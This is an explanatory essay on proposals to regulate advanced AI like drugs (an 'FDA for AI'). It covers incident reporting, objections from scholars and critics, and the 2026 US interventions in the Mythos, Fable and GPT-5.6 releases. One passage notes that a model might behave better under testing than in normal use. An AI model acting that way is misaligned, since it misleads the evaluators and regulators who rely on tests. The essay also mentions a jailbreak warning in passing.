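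In their October 2024 paper on the role of governments, Stein and colleagues recommend linking incident reports to usage data. An incident count is hard to interpret by itself. Fifty complaints about a recruitment tool would be alarming if ten employers used it, but much less so if 10,000 did. Usage data could also show that many employers depend on the same few systems, in which case one biased model could shut the same people out of many jobs.

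Governments could ask companies to report how many requests they refuse and how many accounts they close for misuse, much as platforms report content moderation figures under the Digital Services Act. But a company could improve its figures by looking less hard for misuse.

They could also ask for anonymised chat logs from users who consent. The precedent is the UK's Office for National Statistics, which receives anonymised payment data from card companies. Chat logs are harder to anonymise than payments because people write about themselves. The users who consent may also not be typical. When people download a model and run it on their own computers, there may be no company that could supply usage data.

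The evidence that incident reporting works is encouraging but thin. Stein and colleagues conclude from reviews of healthcare that reporting works best when it leads to standardised corrective action. They write that investigations by transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. They do not explain the difference. Investigations may save lives only where someone has the money and authority to act on them, which would fit the healthcare evidence. Or richer countries may have been making transport safer in other ways at the same time.

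Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, providers of high-risk AI systems must monitor them after sale (Article 72) and report serious incidents (Article 73). Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have a similar duty to report (Article 55). The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, so these duties do not cover near misses, which the 2023 study proposed including.

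In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The review drew on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 participants. Participants wanted guidance on how to report incidents and what to do afterwards. Some did not know whether to report a model's bad behaviour in the same place as an ordinary security flaw. Incident databases each use their own criteria, and participants thought current monitoring relied too much on news coverage.

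Rao and colleagues also note that a harm spread thinly across thousands of people may not be visible in any individual case, so nobody would report it. Better reporting would not solve this problem, which strengthens the case for collecting usage data as well, although their review excludes the adoption of AI across the economy.

Rao and colleagues' report is not fully independent support for Stein's work, since it cites three of Stein's papers and Stein reviewed a draft. It also sets no standards and leaves open who should monitor AI systems and who should fix the problems found.

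## Objections to regulating AI on the model of other industries

Most critics address the general idea of an "FDA for AI", not Stein's studies. They draw on the theory of how approval works, the FDA's history, American law and economics, and the US government's handling of new AI models in 2026. Stein and Dunlop published their FDA study in December 2023, before most of this criticism appeared. In it, they anticipated some of the objections but left others unanswered. That month Justin Hendrix interviewed them about where the FDA model breaks down for a Tech Policy Press podcast episode, *An FDA for AI?* (2023).

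### What approval needs in order to work

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, set out the most thorough objection. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has written a history of the FDA's regulation of drugs. Carpenter and Ezell list Stein and Dunlop's study among proposals for licensing AI. They ask what an industry must be like for regulation by approval to work, and take no position on whether approval is the best way to regulate even drugs.

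Under approval regulation, as they define it, a regulator makes a company test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The power to refuse gives companies a reason to test properly. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made developers report certain test results but gave nobody the power to block a release based on them. Drug companies also have a long-term reason to behave well, because they earn most from their newest products and so will soon need the regulator's approval again.

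The table summarises the conditions that Carpenter and Ezell identify and how far advanced AI meets them.

| Condition | Medicines | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule or device | Uncertain, because users can alter a model |
| Identifiable companies | High costs and patents make developers well known | Mostly met for developers, less so for companies that deploy models |
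| Measurable risks | Known harms with established statistics | Largely missing |
| Visible testing | Developers register drugs before human trials | Uncertain, because companies share little |
| Visible development | Insurers and licensed providers make secret sales difficult | Uncertain, though large training runs need large data centres |
| Supporting institutions | Doctors, insurers, and few companies per disease | At an early stage |

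The first condition matters because regulators need to pool evidence. Thousands of patients take the same drug, so researchers can combine their results. But a customer can fine-tune a model (train it further on new data) or connect it to other software. The altered model may behave differently, so the original test results may no longer apply. Stein and Dunlop's list of planned modifications covers changes made by the developer, but not changes made by other people who download the model.

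Measuring the risks is harder still. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and know how to estimate its probability. With AI, regulators may be able to list a possible harm without knowing how likely it is, and they may fail to think of some harms. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the stress tests that financial regulators run on banks. Both mostly examine scenarios that somebody has already imagined. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in normal use.

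Stein and Dunlop would deal with this ignorance by starting with exploratory evidence and tightening the requirements as tests improve. Carpenter and Ezell also favour learning by experiment, and note that drug regulation took most of a century to develop. But they acknowledge, citing Stein and Dunlop, that society may not be able to recover from the worst AI failures, so those risks may call for strict rules from the start. Both pairs of researchers want regulators to learn as they go, but neither can say how a regulator would learn safely about a disaster that happens only once.

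Even a good test is useless if companies don't run it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. Stein's later work relies heavily on monitoring after release, so it could face the same problem. Carpenter and Ezell also note that US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. Stein and colleagues' estimate of hundreds of public AI auditors is small by comparison, although there are thousands of banks and only a few leading AI developers.

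A company could also develop a model in secret, or abroad. Stein and Dunlop's chip registry and their rule on notifying the regulator before large training runs address secrecy, and Carpenter and Ezell agree that big projects could be detectable because of the computing power they need. Development abroad is harder to address, because a model released in one country can do harm in another. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that common international rules matter more for AI than for medicines. Stein and Dunlop's study for the Ada Lovelace Institute largely leaves out international governance, so it does not fully answer this objection. Drug regulation offers some encouragement, since Europe moved towards the stricter American standards.

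AI models can also pose a risk before release. A failed drug left on a shelf is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a thief could copy an unreleased model. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether regulators should also approve some kinds of development, such as large training runs. Stein and Dunlop propose that developers notify regulators at that stage, but they put the main approval just before release, which would not address the risk from a model stolen earlier.

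Carpenter and Ezell stress that none of this proves approval is impossible. They consider two obstacles the most serious: the difficulty of enforcing the tests and restrictions, and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. The second is the bigger problem for Stein and Dunlop's proposal. More staff and legal powers could improve enforcement, but examiners would still not know which test result should stop a release.

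### What the FDA's history suggests

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and others to discuss what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. The resulting report, *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), refers readers to Stein and Dunlop for an overview of how the FDA regulates medical devices, but the doubts it raises are about the wider idea of modelling AI regulation on the FDA. The group did not seek or reach a consensus, so its conclusions are informed opinion more than findings.

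The group doubted that the FDA's methods would work for foundation models and suggested looking at how financial regulators treat systemic risk. The AI Now Institute memo does not develop the suggestion, but bank supervision shows roughly what it would involve. Supervisors monitor the whole bank rather than approving each loan. In the United States, they collect hundreds or thousands of indicators from each institution every quarter, according to Carpenter and Ezell.

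In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) similarly propose that the law cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. A regulator would then not need to decide when a modified model counts as a new product. But it would still need to know what to look for, and the stress tests before 2008 show that financial regulators can get this wrong too. Supervision would also not stop a dangerous release unless the supervisor could forbid it.

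Stein and Dunlop want to require regulatory approval for the model itself because its faults can spread to every application. A company that builds an application may also be unable to examine the underlying model. Carpenter and Ezell also argue that such companies usually have less expertise and money than the developer and cannot see much of its private information. AI Now's group accepted part of the argument, since it wanted compulsory documentation of foundation models, including their training data, so that others could evaluate the applications. The remaining disagreement is whether a regulator should be able to refuse a model based on that evidence.

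The FDA's history gives some support for giving regulators the power to refuse approval. AI Now's group found that the agency is strongest just before a product enters the market and much weaker afterwards. A drug company has to produce evidence before it can sell, whereas a large technology company can treat fines as a normal cost. The full report cites Amy Kapczynski, a legal scholar who argues that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. Requiring approval could be useful partly because it produces knowledge. This favours Stein and Dunlop's plan to demand extensive disclosure at first, even if the early approval decisions are poor.

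AI Now's group raised a separate problem with measuring benefits. The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its efficacy, but nobody has agreed what efficacy means for AI. A general-purpose model has no single use for which to measure it. A health or energy regulator could measure the benefit of a particular use, but whoever gave Stein and Dunlop's earlier, general approval would have to decide how much risk to accept without knowing the benefit to society.

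The FDA also has help that an AI regulator would lack. Doctors can decline to prescribe an approved drug, and insurers can decline to pay for it. The group called this an important second line of defence when the agency's review has not been strict enough. The sector regulators in Stein and Dunlop's plan could provide some of this protection, but only for high-risk uses.

### Delay, competition and free speech

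Economic critics worry more that requiring approval would hold back technology than that it would miss dangerous models. In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only once they were "proven safe", like an FDA drug. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* replies to that remark and does not mention Stein. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson probably wrote it, since its writers describe a 2023 paper as their own, and AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* credits that paper to Thierer and Chilson. The 2023 paper, R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, called licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation".

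The essay's main example is beta blockers, which treat high blood pressure and other heart conditions. It says the FDA first approved a beta blocker three years after the drug became available in Europe, and it attributes thousands of deaths a year to delays to such drugs. People blame officials when an approved drug does harm, but not when patients die waiting for approval. The essay argues that this problem would be worse with AI, since delaying a model could hold back progress across the whole economy, including in diagnosis and cybersecurity.

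The incentive the essay describes is real, but the essay leaves out the people a refusal protects, as when the FDA declined to approve thalidomide. It also compares the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model stays current. The drug figure covers everything from discovery to registration, including research that companies would do without a regulator. A 30-day review, the maximum in the US government's 2026 framework, would take up 7 to 10 per cent of a model's time on the market, a significant loss but far smaller than the comparison suggests.

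Stein and Dunlop propose to limit delay by starting with light requirements and offering faster procedures for clearly promising AI. They do not weigh what is lost by waiting against the harm that approval might prevent. Staged access is a better answer where the delayed use is defensive, because security teams could use a model to find and fix weaknesses while the review continued. The essay accepts that defenders should get powerful tools early, so the disagreement is over whether the government may withhold the model from everyone else during the review.

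The essay also argues that approval would favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand long waits. AEI's *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy* similarly warns that licensing could become a "competitive moat", and prefers industry standards that develop from experience. The advice and lower fees that Stein and Dunlop suggest for small companies would not help much if delay were the main burden.

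The legal objection is specific to the United States, where courts rarely allow prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before it is published. The essay says that requiring approval for tools that generate speech would look much like a prior restraint, but gives the point only a short paragraph. Vagle (2026) makes a more careful case in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. Vagle thinks it is unclear whether they count as speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections anyway.

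Free speech protections could change how approval works. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to prove that it could lawfully ban a film, and to get a prompt decision from a court. If judges applied the same rule to AI models, the government would have to justify each refusal, whereas Stein and Dunlop want the developer to carry the burden of proof.

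A law could perhaps combine the two by requiring developers to hand over their evidence and the government to justify a refusal. The regulator would then know more than it does without a gate, but would have to let a model through when the evidence was unclear. Stein and Dunlop do not discuss free speech. The objection matters less for their proposals to British and European regulators, who work under different constitutional rules.

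### American practice in 2026

The US government began to intervene in model releases in 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. The intervention shows how much an approval system can differ from the FDA's. It was not Stein's policy, and it does not test whether Stein's proposals would work.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government would review certain advanced models for up to 30 days, mainly for cybersecurity and national security risks, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains. The order states that it creates no compulsory licensing. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads this as a rejection of an FDA for AI, but notes that the order also calls for a government benchmark to detect dangerous models, which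 a compulsory system would need.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, the version for general use, three days earlier, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in practice the public lost all access. The models returned on 1 July, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

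In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a wider launch. In August, Adam Conner argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that these steps together amounted to licensing.

The table compares the two cases with FDA approval.

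| | FDA, Class III device | Mythos and Fable | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before sale | After release | Before general release |
| Evidence standard | Agreed before the trial | None published | None published |
| Burden of proof | On the developer | Not stated | Not stated |
| Decision | Approval or refusal | Export-control order | Request, then a reported "green light" |

The clearest difference is the lack of a published standard. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the June withdrawal apparently followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and was not based on formal tests or agreed thresholds. The framework might have supplied such thresholds later, but in mid-October Conner noted that the administration had still not published it. It was unclear even which models it covered. RUSI describes the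 threshold for early government access as classified. Developers cannot prepare for a secret standard, however demanding it is, and outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it consistently.

The burden of proof is harder to judge. In practice, doubt worked against Anthropic and OpenAI, because their models stayed off the market while officials decided. The FDA's system is similar, but a company that applies to the FDA knows what it has to prove, while neither AI company had a published test to pass.

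The June order was a formal decision, though not a finding that a model had failed a safety review. It is less clear whether the government made a decision about GPT-5.6. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC the government does not approve releases, while two people familiar with the matter said it was dictating who could have access. A company would struggle to appeal a decision if the government denied making it.

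The legal basis is also weak. Just Security argues that compulsory approval would need authority from Congress, and that the executive order cites no existing law that grants it. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, export-control law is a poor fit for the June withdrawal. The FDA, by contrast, acts under statutes that specify what companies must submit.

Secrecy strengthens some objections to approval. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, points out that officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other without the public knowing. It accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. Publishing the test results and the reasons for these decisions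 would also make it possible to learn from them, as Carpenter and Ezell hope regulators will. Without that information, nobody outside the government can tell whether the June withdrawal prevented any harm.
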